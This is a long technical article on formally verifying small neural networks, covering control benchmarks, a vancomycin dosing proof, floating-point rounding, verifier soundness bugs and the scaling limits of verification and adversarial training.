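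A simple example is a cart at position x with a target at 0. A network returns the command u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, and the next position is x + 0.5·u, so the cart halves its distance to the target at every step. Suppose a tool keeps separate intervals for x and u but doesn't track the relation between them. If x starts between −1 and 1, so does u, and the next position appears to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the tool's interval extends to about 58 in each direction, although the cart is within 0.001 of the target.

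Practical tools track the relation between state and command, often with polynomials, and split the set of starting states into pieces when that isn't enough. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on twelve benchmark control problems, each with a simulated physical system. All the networks were small, with at most five hidden layers, a thousand units and twelve inputs.

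One small network that has been verified is a cruise controller with 20 units in each layer. In the test scenario, two cars drive at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres apart, and the car in front suddenly slows down. The controller must keep the gap above 10 metres plus the distance its car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the start. It acts every tenth of a second, so a proof for five seconds covers 50 control steps. All four verification tools found such a proof, and the slowest took 3.2 seconds.

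Other problems took much more work. For a simulated quadrotor that has to reach a given height and stay there, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach found a proof only after shrinking the starting set to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions.

The tools failed almost entirely on two problems. The first is a controller that balances a pole on a cart. It acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to follow 500 control steps. CORA's proof applies to a starting set with each side cut to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. The second is a spacecraft-docking controller, which must keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the other craft. No tool could verify it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed rule.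 The safety margin is also very small, because the fastest and closest state in the starting set is within 2% of the speed limit before the controller acts.

### A violated rule without a collision

The competition also includes a closed-loop version of vertical collision avoidance. It uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with three inputs and five layers of 20 ReLUs. At the start, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below ours and 25 seconds away horizontally, and ours is descending towards its altitude. The vertical separation must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps.

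A pilot who follows an advisory can choose among several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach simplified this by assuming that the pilot always picks the middle one or always picks the worst one, and they agreed on every result:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
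| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The networks broke the rule in five of the eight cases, but no network could have avoided four of those violations. In one example, the aircraft is 129 feet above the other and descending at 25.5 feet per second. The strongest climb in the model is a third of the acceleration of gravity. Even if the pilot starts that climb at once, the separation after two seconds is 99.5 feet, just inside the forbidden zone. If the aircraft is descending at 28.5 feet per second, the separation is 93.5 feet.

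The aircraft are also still 23 seconds apart horizontally at that moment. A near mid-air collision requires both less than 100 feet of vertical separation and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, while the rule checks only vertical separation. The counterexamples are valid, but they mostly show that the rule and the starting set are mismatched.

Whether a controller obeys its rule can depend on how the tool models the control loop. Three of the tools proved that a controller for a single pendulum obeys its rule when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as responding continuously, and in that model the same controller breaks the rule. An engineer would have to know which model matches the hardware.

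### The one controller trained for proof

One of the twelve problems directly tests whether training can make a loop easier to verify. A simulated robot has to reach a goal within six seconds without hitting an obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues provide two controllers with the same design, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions, and the other from set-based training, which updates the weights for a whole set of possible states at once.

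| Tool | Ordinary controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 412 seconds | proved in 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 135 seconds | proved in 22 seconds |
| JuliaReach | no proof | proved in 7.6 seconds |
| immrax | no result given | proved in 33 seconds |

CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the controller trained with the second method. Sasaki and colleagues call that method adversarial training, but it is closer to certified training, which has a similar effect on image classifiers.

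This is the clearest evidence here that training and verification work well together for a control task. But it comes from one pair of networks, and the comparison doesn't cover how well each robot drives outside the tested conditions. The experiments on real robots by Lechner and colleagues are a reason to measure that.

### Proofs that don't run out

The competition's proofs cover periods of 1 to 40 seconds. A pacemaker or an aircraft has to stay safe for much longer, and adding more rounds doesn't help if the computed sets keep growing.

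A certificate avoids this by reducing the endless sequence to one step. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state. It must be zero or less at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe state. The remaining condition is that the system can't cross from one side to the other:

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0.

If these conditions hold, the system starts on the safe side and stays there for any number of steps. For the cart, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. The next position is x/2, so if |x| is at most 1, it is still at most 1 after the next step. A single query is therefore enough to prove that the cart stays safe, which ten rounds of intervals could not do. A Lyapunov function is a related certificate whose value falls at every step, which proves that the system settles at its target.

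Such a function is hard to guess for real systems, so researchers train a second network to represent it. A tool called FOSSIL trains a candidate certificate, uses a solver to search for a state where the candidate fails, adds that state to the training data, and trains again. This resembles adversarial training, with an exact solver in place of the gradient attack. The process ends with a proof if the solver finds no more failures, but it is not guaranteed to end.

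A more expressive certificate can fit a more complicated safe region but is harder to verify, according to a survey by Dawson and colleagues cited in *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026). That helps explain why the networks in this line of research are tiny, including the 275-parameter quadrotor controller in the annual competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new way of discarding cases in α,β-CROWN cut both problem size and total running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions.

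Another option is for people to write the proof about the physical system and use the verifier only to check the network. In VerSAILLE, Teuber and colleagues start with a set of commands already proved safe for all time in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about physical systems. They use this set to derive a rule for a single network output, and any network that obeys the rule has the same guarantee. They demonstrated the method on collision-avoidance benchmarks.

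### A drug controller with a proof for any number of doses

Sirman and colleagues divided the work in the same way for a medical task, dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little fails to cure the patient, and too much damages the kidneys. Their network chooses a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: blood concentration of the drug, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and about 9,000 parameters.

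The property they wanted is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, for any number of doses. They started with a standard model of what a single dose D does to the concentration after a time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑ·t) − e^(−kₐ·t)).

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which the body eliminates it, and V is the volume in which it spreads. The concentration peaks at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

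The formula contains exponentials, which Marabou can't handle. But the height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so for one patient it is K·D, where K is a fixed number. The rule for the network then becomes linear. If c is the current concentration and f(c) is the dose that the network chooses,

c + K·f(c) ≤ safe limit.

As an invented example, let kₐ be 1 per hour, kₑ 0.1 per hour and V 50 litres. The peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and every 100 mg raises the concentration by at most 1.55 mg per litre. If the limit is 20 mg per litre and the patient's concentration is 8, the network may give up to about 775 mg.

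This rule about one dose is enough for all of them, by the following argument:

1. When the network chooses a dose, the concentration is within the limit.
2. The rule keeps the new dose's peak, added to the current concentration, within the limit.
3. What remains of earlier doses can only fall, because the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak.
4. The concentration is therefore still within the limit when the next dose is due, and the argument starts again.

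Sirman and colleagues checked the argument in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Marabou checks that the network follows the rule for all ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, and the stated ranges of temperature and blood count. A language called Vehicle generates both the Marabou queries and the Rocq assumptions from one specification, so the two halves of the proof refer to the same rule.

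The rates and the volume are parameters of the specification, so the method can be used for different patients. Each set of values requires a new check of the network, but the general argument in Rocq stays the same.

The theorem as written has a gap because its total includes only the doses that the controller has given. Drug already in the patient's blood at the start affects the first dose but is left out of the total after that. The four-step argument also works if the total includes that drug, so the gap looks repairable.

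The medical model is a larger limitation. It describes a drug taken by mouth, but doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model also treats the whole body as a single compartment. Sirman and colleagues say that they chose simplified equations to keep the proof tractable, and that the method would suit any oral drug with different constants.

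Vancomycert is a case study also offered as a benchmark. Its network was trained in the ordinary way, without adversarial training, on data from 50 simulated patients treated for 24 days by a rule-based controller. The paper mentions that the training loss could include the rule itself, but this was not done. The study involved no real patient data or clinical use.

They also acknowledge that they did not evaluate the network's performance. The network's purpose was to show that a trained network could satisfy the specification. The specification sets only an upper limit, so a doctor still would not know whether the network gives patients enough of the drug to treat their infections. A network that gave every patient almost no drug would also satisfy it.

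## What can still go wrong after a proof?

The proof about the dosing network was too narrow because its rule covered only overdoses. Gaps like this between the proof and the device's behavior can exist even when a network is small enough for a verifier to settle every query.

### Rain, rotation and stickers

Most proofs about image classifiers cover a box around a test image, in which each pixel may change by at most ε. With ε at 8/255, that is about 3% of the brightness range. Many physical changes fall outside this box, so the proof doesn't apply to them. A white sticker on a black surface changes the pixels it covers by the full range. Turning a digit by a few degrees flips pixels at the edges of its strokes from black to white, and rain brightens some parts of a scene and blurs others.

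Stickers are the easiest of these to include. If an engineer lets the covered pixels take any value and holds the rest fixed, the set of allowed inputs is still a box. A 5 by 5 pixel patch fits on a 28 by 28 pixel digit image in 576 positions, so checking them all takes 576 queries per image.

Dimming and rotation are harder because they change many inputs together. Suppose that dimmer light multiplies both inputs of the toy network by the same factor t. The input (1, 0.5) becomes (t, 0.5·t), and the margin is t, so the network is still right at t = 0.2, with a fifth of the light left. A perturbation set around (1, 0.5) that includes the dimmed input (0.2, 0.1) needs an ε of at least 0.8. The network isn't robust for any ε of 0.5 or more, so the usual property fails even though the network handles dimming well.

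One solution is to compute the range of values each pixel can take under the physical change. MetaRoom, a problem set described by Kaulen and colleagues, does this for camera movement. Its developers started from dense three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes and worked out each pixel's lowest and highest values over a small range of camera positions. The verifier then checks all images whose pixel values lie within those limits.

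In MetaRoom, only the camera's position along one axis or its angle around one axis changes. But the box has 5,376 dimensions and includes many pictures that no camera position would produce. That is probably why the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm in either direction or 0.00025 degrees. Covering one centimetre of travel would take 500 such boxes for each scene. This is feasible for one scene and one direction, but the number multiplies if the camera can also turn.

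### Putting a generator in front

Another approach is to place a generative network, which turns a few numbers into an image, in front of the network being checked. The verifier treats the two as one network and searches over those few numbers instead of the pixels. For the toy network, the generative network could be a single layer that computes (t, 0.5·t) from t, so the query would have one input.

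The LinearizeNN problem set uses this method for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The joined network has only four inputs. Two describe the aircraft's state: its distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. The other two are latent variables, which stand for changes in the surroundings and range from −0.8 to 0.8. The rule requires the steering command to stay close to a simple linear formula:

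A·x + b + lower limit ≤ command ≤ A·x + b + upper limit.

x is the input, and A and b are fixed numbers for one region of the inputs. An engineer with this proof can analyse the aircraft's motion using the formula in place of the network, as long as the analysis allows for the error between the two limits.

The proof applies to the real system only if the generator's images match what the real camera would record. If the generator learned only from dry days, it may be unable to produce a wet taxiway at any setting of its latent variables. In the toy example, suppose the second sensor reads 0.15 too low. At t = 0.2 the network then receives (0.2, −0.05), the margin is −0.1, and the network picks the wrong label. The proof is still correct for the generator's version of dimming, but the real sensor behaves differently.

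A related problem set, cGAN, checks the generator itself. The generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. This can expose a faulty generator, but the developers trained the two networks together, so a proof that they agree doesn't show that either matches a real camera.

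So the engineer has to compare generated images with real ones, including images from bad weather, and that comparison is a test on a finite number of samples. The generator also makes the network larger. The smallest combined network in the cGAN set has about 500,000 parameters, despite having only five inputs. A controller that reads distances and speeds directly needs neither the generator nor the image comparison, which is another reason to prefer such inputs in critical functions.

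### Between and beyond the samples

The bearing-life estimator reads a window of 400 to 800 measurements at a time. Each of its robustness properties in the competition starts from one recorded window, picked at random from the test data. Each property allows only 2 to 16 of the measurements to change, by 5% to 40%, according to Kaulen and colleagues. A proof for 16 measurements out of 400 assumes the other 384 keep their recorded values, so it doesn't cover a cable fault that disturbs all 400 at once.

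Filling the gaps between samples with more boxes works only when there are few inputs. If each box spans a tenth of the range of every input, covering the whole space takes 100,000 boxes for five inputs and 10⁴⁰⁰ for 400 inputs. One team covered a simplified collision-avoidance problem with 304,000 boxes, but the bearing estimator has too many inputs for anyone to do the same.

Proofs around samples are still useful for statistical estimates. Suppose an engineer picks 1,000 windows at random from real operation and the verifier proves the property for 950 of them. Then the property probably holds for at least about 94% of future windows from the same source. This doesn't guarantee that the property holds for the next window, and the estimate is no longer valid if the source changes, for example when the airline starts flying in a hotter climate.

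Where the task allows it, it is better to prove a rule for the whole region of possible inputs, as in the cersyve control tasks. That region still has limits, so a device can check each reading against them before it runs the network, and switch to a simple fallback if the reading is outside them. The check takes almost no computation, and without it the network may run on unexpected readings that the proof doesn't cover.

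Boxes can also contain too much. Ladner and colleagues explain that the developers of the safeNLP set altered characters and words in each sentence and had a language model rephrase it. A separate model turned every version into a list of numbers, and the property covers the smallest box containing all these lists. A user's wording may fall outside the box. But most points inside it correspond to no sentence, so some of the 647 counterexamples found in 2025 may be lists of numbers that no user's sentence could produce. An engineer would need to look for a real sentence near each counterexample before deciding that the network is unsafe.

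### The device doesn't use real numbers

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas a device stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every operation. The usual format, 32-bit floating point, keeps about seven significant digits. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1.

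A small example comes from Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Some networks use smooth, S-shaped sigmoid functions in place of the ReLU, and SoftSign is a common substitute for these that takes less computation:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

An estimator proved monotonic in exact arithmetic could still fail to be monotonic on the device because of rounding. For example, SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375 and SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. The 32-bit numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those between 8 and 16, so when the device adds 1 to 15.00000286, it has to round the sum up and then divides by slightly too much.

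Since the device runs a program, one could instead verify that program with tools that model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property being checked holds for 450 of the programs and fails for 462. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest.

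The tools' results varied widely around the averages. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The researchers also help develop ESBMC, but ran it unmodified. PeSCo declared ten false properties true, which is a more dangerous error than a false alarm.

Size was the main obstacle. For single layers with at most ten values, the tools solved 42% of the problems on average. For controllers with two layers of 64 to 256 units, trained for tasks such as docking a spacecraft, CBMC solved 80 of 296 problems and the other seven tools solved none. These controllers are small by the standards of neural network verification, so checking the program itself isn't yet a practical replacement.

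In the same study, Manino and colleagues reran the counterexamples for 208 false properties from the neural network competition on the translated C code. For 206 of the properties, at least one counterexample still worked, so exact arithmetic was a good guide to real failures in these networks. They had no comparable check for the true properties and had to trust the competition's verdicts.

For a small network, a practical way to allow for rounding error is to prove slightly more than necessary. Each 32-bit operation changes its result by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. In the toy network, this adds up to an error of less than one millionth in the margin anywhere in the square with ε = 0.45, where the lowest true margin is 0.1. So if an engineer proves that the margin is at least 0.001, not just above zero, the device will also pick the right label. In a larger network the errors can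 grow from layer to layer, so the engineer has to compute a limit on them. Monotonicity needs a different allowance, such as letting the estimate move the wrong way by a millionth.

The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for this. A tool can do so by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For a network with a single input, engineers can avoid the problem by running the program on every possible value. Manino and colleagues did this for networks with inputs between −2 and 3, which covers about two billion 32-bit numbers. A second input with the same range would raise the number of cases to about four quintillion.

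### The same counterexample on two machines

Rounding also makes it hard to say when a counterexample is real. Because some counterexamples in the 2025 competition worked on one machine and not on another, the organisers counted incorrect results in two ways, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. The table gives both counts and the one for 2026:

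| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tools gave the same answers under both 2025 rules, but a tolerance of one millionth changed whether 433 of them were scored as right or wrong, in each case from right to wrong. SobolBox, whose developers declared it unsound, gave 382 of these answers.

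Ladner and colleagues explain that adding a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. Their fixed reference set-up, introduced in 2026, makes verdicts reproducible, but it also rounds, so it can't settle borderline cases for every device. An engineer with a particular device can avoid this problem by using that device as the reference. If a counterexample narrowly fails there, the sensible conclusion is that the margin is too small, whether it is slightly positive or slightly negative.

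### When the verifier is wrong

The counts in the table measure bugs imperfectly. They include cases where a tool reported a failure without supplying a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 incorrect results in 2026, probably for this reason, since the organisers credited it with no counterexamples. The counts also miss any false proof that no other tool refuted.

In 2023, for example, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every query in a set of image classifiers, and no other tool found a counterexample for any query. According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver it used.

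SoundnessBench, the set of networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, gets around this because its developers know that those properties are false. Any claimed proof reveals a bug. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on it, with two versions of Marabou:

| Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, convolutional or fully connected | 137 | none |
| Average pooling | 20 | up to 10 by α,β-CROWN and 10 by NeuralSAT |
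| Tanh units | 18 | 10 by Marabou's 2023 version |
| Sigmoid units | 11 | none |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 19 by Marabou's 2023 version |

Average pooling moves a small window across its input and outputs the average of the values at each position. The auto_LiRPA library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so the bounds were wrong when windows overlapped, and the library gave no warning. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used this library and so had the same error, and their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers again suspected its link to an external solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

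The first row of the table is the most relevant to small controllers. No tool gave a false proof for a plain ReLU network, the type used in ACAS Xu and most of the other controllers described so far. The tools often ran out of time on these queries, so this is weaker evidence than 137 correct answers would have been. It still suggests that bugs are more likely when a tool handles less common types of layer, and that a simple design is a good way to avoid them.

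Another source of known answers is logic. The SAT ReLU problem set starts with random formulas made of true-or-false variables, some of which can be satisfied and some of which can't. It turns each formula into a ReLU network. For instance, an input x between 0 and 1 is a proper true-or-false value only if

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0,

because the left side is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive everywhere in between. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the proposer knows the right verdict for all 100 problems in advance.

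Testing verifiers on problems with known answers has led to large corrections. Manino and colleagues reran old versions of ESBMC and traced a surge of wrong answers in 2022 and 2023 to a faulty implementation of one algorithm, which nobody had noticed until an earlier edition of their test set came out. Wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version, but the 2025 version gave ten. An engineer should therefore rerun such tests on the exact tool version used in a project, and choose a second verifier that doesn't share its main library with the first.

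### Proofs that a second program can check

Testing a verifier can reveal bugs but can't show that none are left. In proof checking, the verifier outputs a record of its proof and a much simpler program checks each step, which removes the need to trust the verifier. For the toy network at ε = 0.45, the record needs only the two cases of the earlier split, each with its margin formula and that formula's lowest value.

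The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole square, that each formula matches the network in its case, and that the lowest values are correct. It doesn't need to search for a good split or choose slopes, which are the parts that make a verifier long and complicated. A bug in the search can then waste time, but it can't make the checker accept a false proof.

A proof record needs an entry for every case the verifier closed, so harder queries produce longer files that take more time to check. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing proof-producing methods are each tied to a specific verifier, so most other tools don't have one. The competition's organisers named mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026, so even the best scores still come from tools whose proofs nobody has checked in this way.

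Checking the reasoning also doesn't help if the checker has the wrong network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file, and give the file to the verifier. Some export methods record only the operations from one run, so the file is missing any branch that run didn't take. Programs can also treat the edges of an image differently, or leave a layer in training mode. The proof may then be correct for a network that differs slightly from the one in the device.

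TorchLean tries to remove these conversions. It is built in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program checks every mathematical step. The engineer defines the network once and uses that definition to train, run and verify it, with either exact numbers or 32-bit arithmetic. An outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN can still do the search, but Lean checks the bounds it returns against the shared definition. Two of TorchLean's developers also lead the α,β-CROWN team.

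TorchLean requires extra work, because the engineer has to write the network in Lean or import it, and can use only the operations that TorchLean supports. The engineer also has to trust the fast code that runs on graphics processors, which George and colleagues acknowledge is outside the proof. A small controller can avoid that gap by running on an ordinary processor, although its compiler and hardware would still need the usual checks.

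For the vancomycin controller, Rocq checked the general argument about repeated doses but took Marabou's result about the network as an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. Rocq would therefore still accept the theorem if Marabou's result were wrong.

Sirman and colleagues also computed the exponentials in the dose formula separately and passed in rounded values. Each value must be rounded in the direction that makes the computed peak too high, which depends on whether the body absorbs the drug faster than it eliminates it. The printed paper swaps the two cases. In the usual case, where absorption is faster, following the text would make the computed peak slightly too low. With enough decimal places the error would be negligible, and the specification may have the cases right. But neither Marabou nor Rocq could detect the mistake, because both would use the rounded values without checking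 them.

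## Why do both methods weaken as networks grow?

A verifier proves a property only if its search finishes, and on a larger network it often runs out of time or memory first. Adversarial training always finishes, but each update takes more computation on a larger network, and some attacks still succeed against the trained network. Verification is limited by the difficulty of the logical problem it must solve, while adversarial training is limited mainly by computation and by which attacks engineers choose to train against.

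### A logic puzzle inside a network

When Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017, they also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. This problem is in NP because running the network on a proposed counterexample is enough to check it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers have looked for such a method since the early 1970s without finding one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

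The proof, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, translates another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three parts each, such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to make every clause true at once. In the translation, each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause gets one ReLU that returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

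"a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(c − a − b)

"b or c or not a" becomes ReLU(a − b − c)

The first ReLU returns 1 only when c is 1 and both a and b are 0, which is the one case that makes its clause false. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, each variable also contributes the term used in the SAT ReLU problem set, a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1. Let T be the sum of all these terms. The verifier then has to prove that

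T > 0 for every input between 0 and 1.

No term can be negative, so a counterexample must have T = 0. This means it assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause is satisfied. For these two clauses, a = b = c = 0 is such an assignment. A verifier that answered every such query quickly would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The network needs only one hidden layer, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify.

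NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The SAT ReLU set contains 100 puzzles with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools settled all 100 puzzles in 2025. Another tool, PyRAT, found solutions to all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. A tool can stop searching once it finds a solution, but to prove that none exists it has to rule out every combination, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations.

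### More cases and looser bounds

With k undecided ReLUs, branch and bound may have to examine up to 2ᵏ cases. At 1,000 cases per second, the worst case takes about 17 minutes for 20 undecided ReLUs, 12 days for 30, and 35 years for 40. Doubling the number of computers lets the verifier handle only one more undecided ReLU in the same time.

Good bounds rule out most cases early, but bounds get looser with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example that uses the same two sums as the toy network, with both inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the next adds them. The result is 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval bounds give −4 to 4 because they are computed as if the two sums were independent. If such layers repeat without ReLUs in between, the computed range is twice too wide after two layers, 32 times too wide after ten, and about 1,000 times too wide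 after twenty.

The same researchers measured this effect on networks for handwritten digits with 256 units per layer and ε at 0.02. They compared linear relaxation with a version that used interval bounds for some of the inner layers. On the smallest network, the two versions agreed except for rounding. On the next network up in size, the bounds differed by up to 5.6. On the deepest, they differed by up to 792, and a bound that is hundreds too low is useless for proving that a margin is positive.

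Loose bounds also create more cases, because wider limits l and u leave more ReLUs undecided and increase the error each one adds. The upper line in linear relaxation is too high by up to −l·u/(u − l), which is 0.31 for the undecided unit in the toy network at ε = 0.45. Doubling both limits doubles this error. In a deep network, the verifier therefore has more units to split and starts from worse bounds.

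### How large is too large?

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that NP-completeness makes formal verification intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Yet in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about VGGNet16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters and more than 13 million ReLUs. The table shows its results on six problem sets from that year:

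| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | What may change | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 5 | flight conditions within a region | 186 of 186 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | both inputs, from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | pixels, as a camera moves very slightly | 99 of 100 |
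| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | every pixel value | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | every pixel value, by 1/255 | 125 of 200 |

The vision transformers have the lowest success rate, even though they have about as many parameters as the smallest bearing-life estimator, so parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty.

The TLL networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. Many of their weights are also zero, which makes the parameter count misleading.

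In VGGNet16, a small perturbation set can leave most first-layer ReLUs unchanged. The layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of its 3.2 million ReLUs. The verifier can treat the rest as constants. MetaRoom's tiny camera movements similarly leave most ReLUs fixed as either active or inactive.

In the vision transformers, every pixel can change. A transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them in a step called attention, so a change in one patch can immediately affect the others. Attention multiplies together numbers that each depend on the input, and it also uses exponentials. Fixing every ReLU as on or off therefore doesn't make the bounds exact, and the verifier has to split on other quantities too.

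The benchmarks in the table differ in more than network size. The CIFAR-100 and transformer sets exclude queries that simple bound propagation could prove, which lowers their success rates. Time limits also differ. In the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues list an average of 20 minutes per query for VGGNet16 and about 100 seconds for the transformers.

A problem set called Relusplitter isolates the number of undecided ReLUs more cleanly. It takes an existing network and rewrites it so that it computes the same function with more undecided units. One way to do this is to use the identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). In the toy network at ε = 0.45, the first unit is always on and returns x1 + x2, which lies between 0.6 and 2.4. An equivalent network could compute

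ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x1 − x2) + 1.5.

The result is the same for every input in the square, but the verifier now has two undecided units instead of one decided unit. On the Relusplitter set, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the queries, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%. All three had settled at least 99% on ACAS Xu, one of the four sources of the original networks. Some of the drop is because the other three sources are image classifiers.

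The limit of a few thousand neurons therefore does not hold in general. It describes the solvers of 2017 fairly well, and it is a reasonable warning about the common task of proving that an image classifier trained without bounds is robust when every pixel can change by a useful amount. Network size matters much less for a controller with five inputs.

### Dividing the work among GPUs

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. The usual software for bound propagation has to fit the whole network and the matrices for its linear bounds on one GPU. For a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, the weights alone take about 4 GB.

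In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from large-model training to divide this load between two GPUs. The first, tensor parallelism, splits the calculations within each layer. On a wide network with one hidden layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks it forced the program to use interval bounds for some units, which caused the errors of up to 792 described above.

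The second, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights and reassembles one layer at a time. It left the bounds bit-for-bit identical and cut peak memory on wide networks by 34% to 39%.

Once branch and bound starts, however, α,β-CROWN needs far more memory for slopes than for weights, because it stores adjustable slopes for the ReLUs in every case it is working on. For one digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, so splitting the weights saved nothing. A larger image network had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting the slopes as the next step. That would let a verifier handle more cases at once, but the number of cases could still double with each undecided ReLU.

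### Larger models are often more robust

Adversarial training doesn't have this exponential growth in computing time. With seven attack steps, it takes about eight times as long as ordinary training, whatever the size of the network. For a very large model, though, that could mean training for eight months instead of one.

In return, larger networks usually resist attacks better. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% under AutoAttack with a much larger network and many synthetic training images. Later that year, *MeanSparse* reported then-record accuracies of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet, where the usual ε is 4/255.

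Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how robust accuracy grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. Their formulas predict that it rises slowly and levels off at around 90%, and that getting far beyond their own result by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, which Bartoldson also worked on, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) still describe robustness as unsolved even on this small data set.

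Part of the 90% ceiling comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some attacks within 8/255 had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. As in the stripes example, a network that still gave the original label for these images would be wrong.

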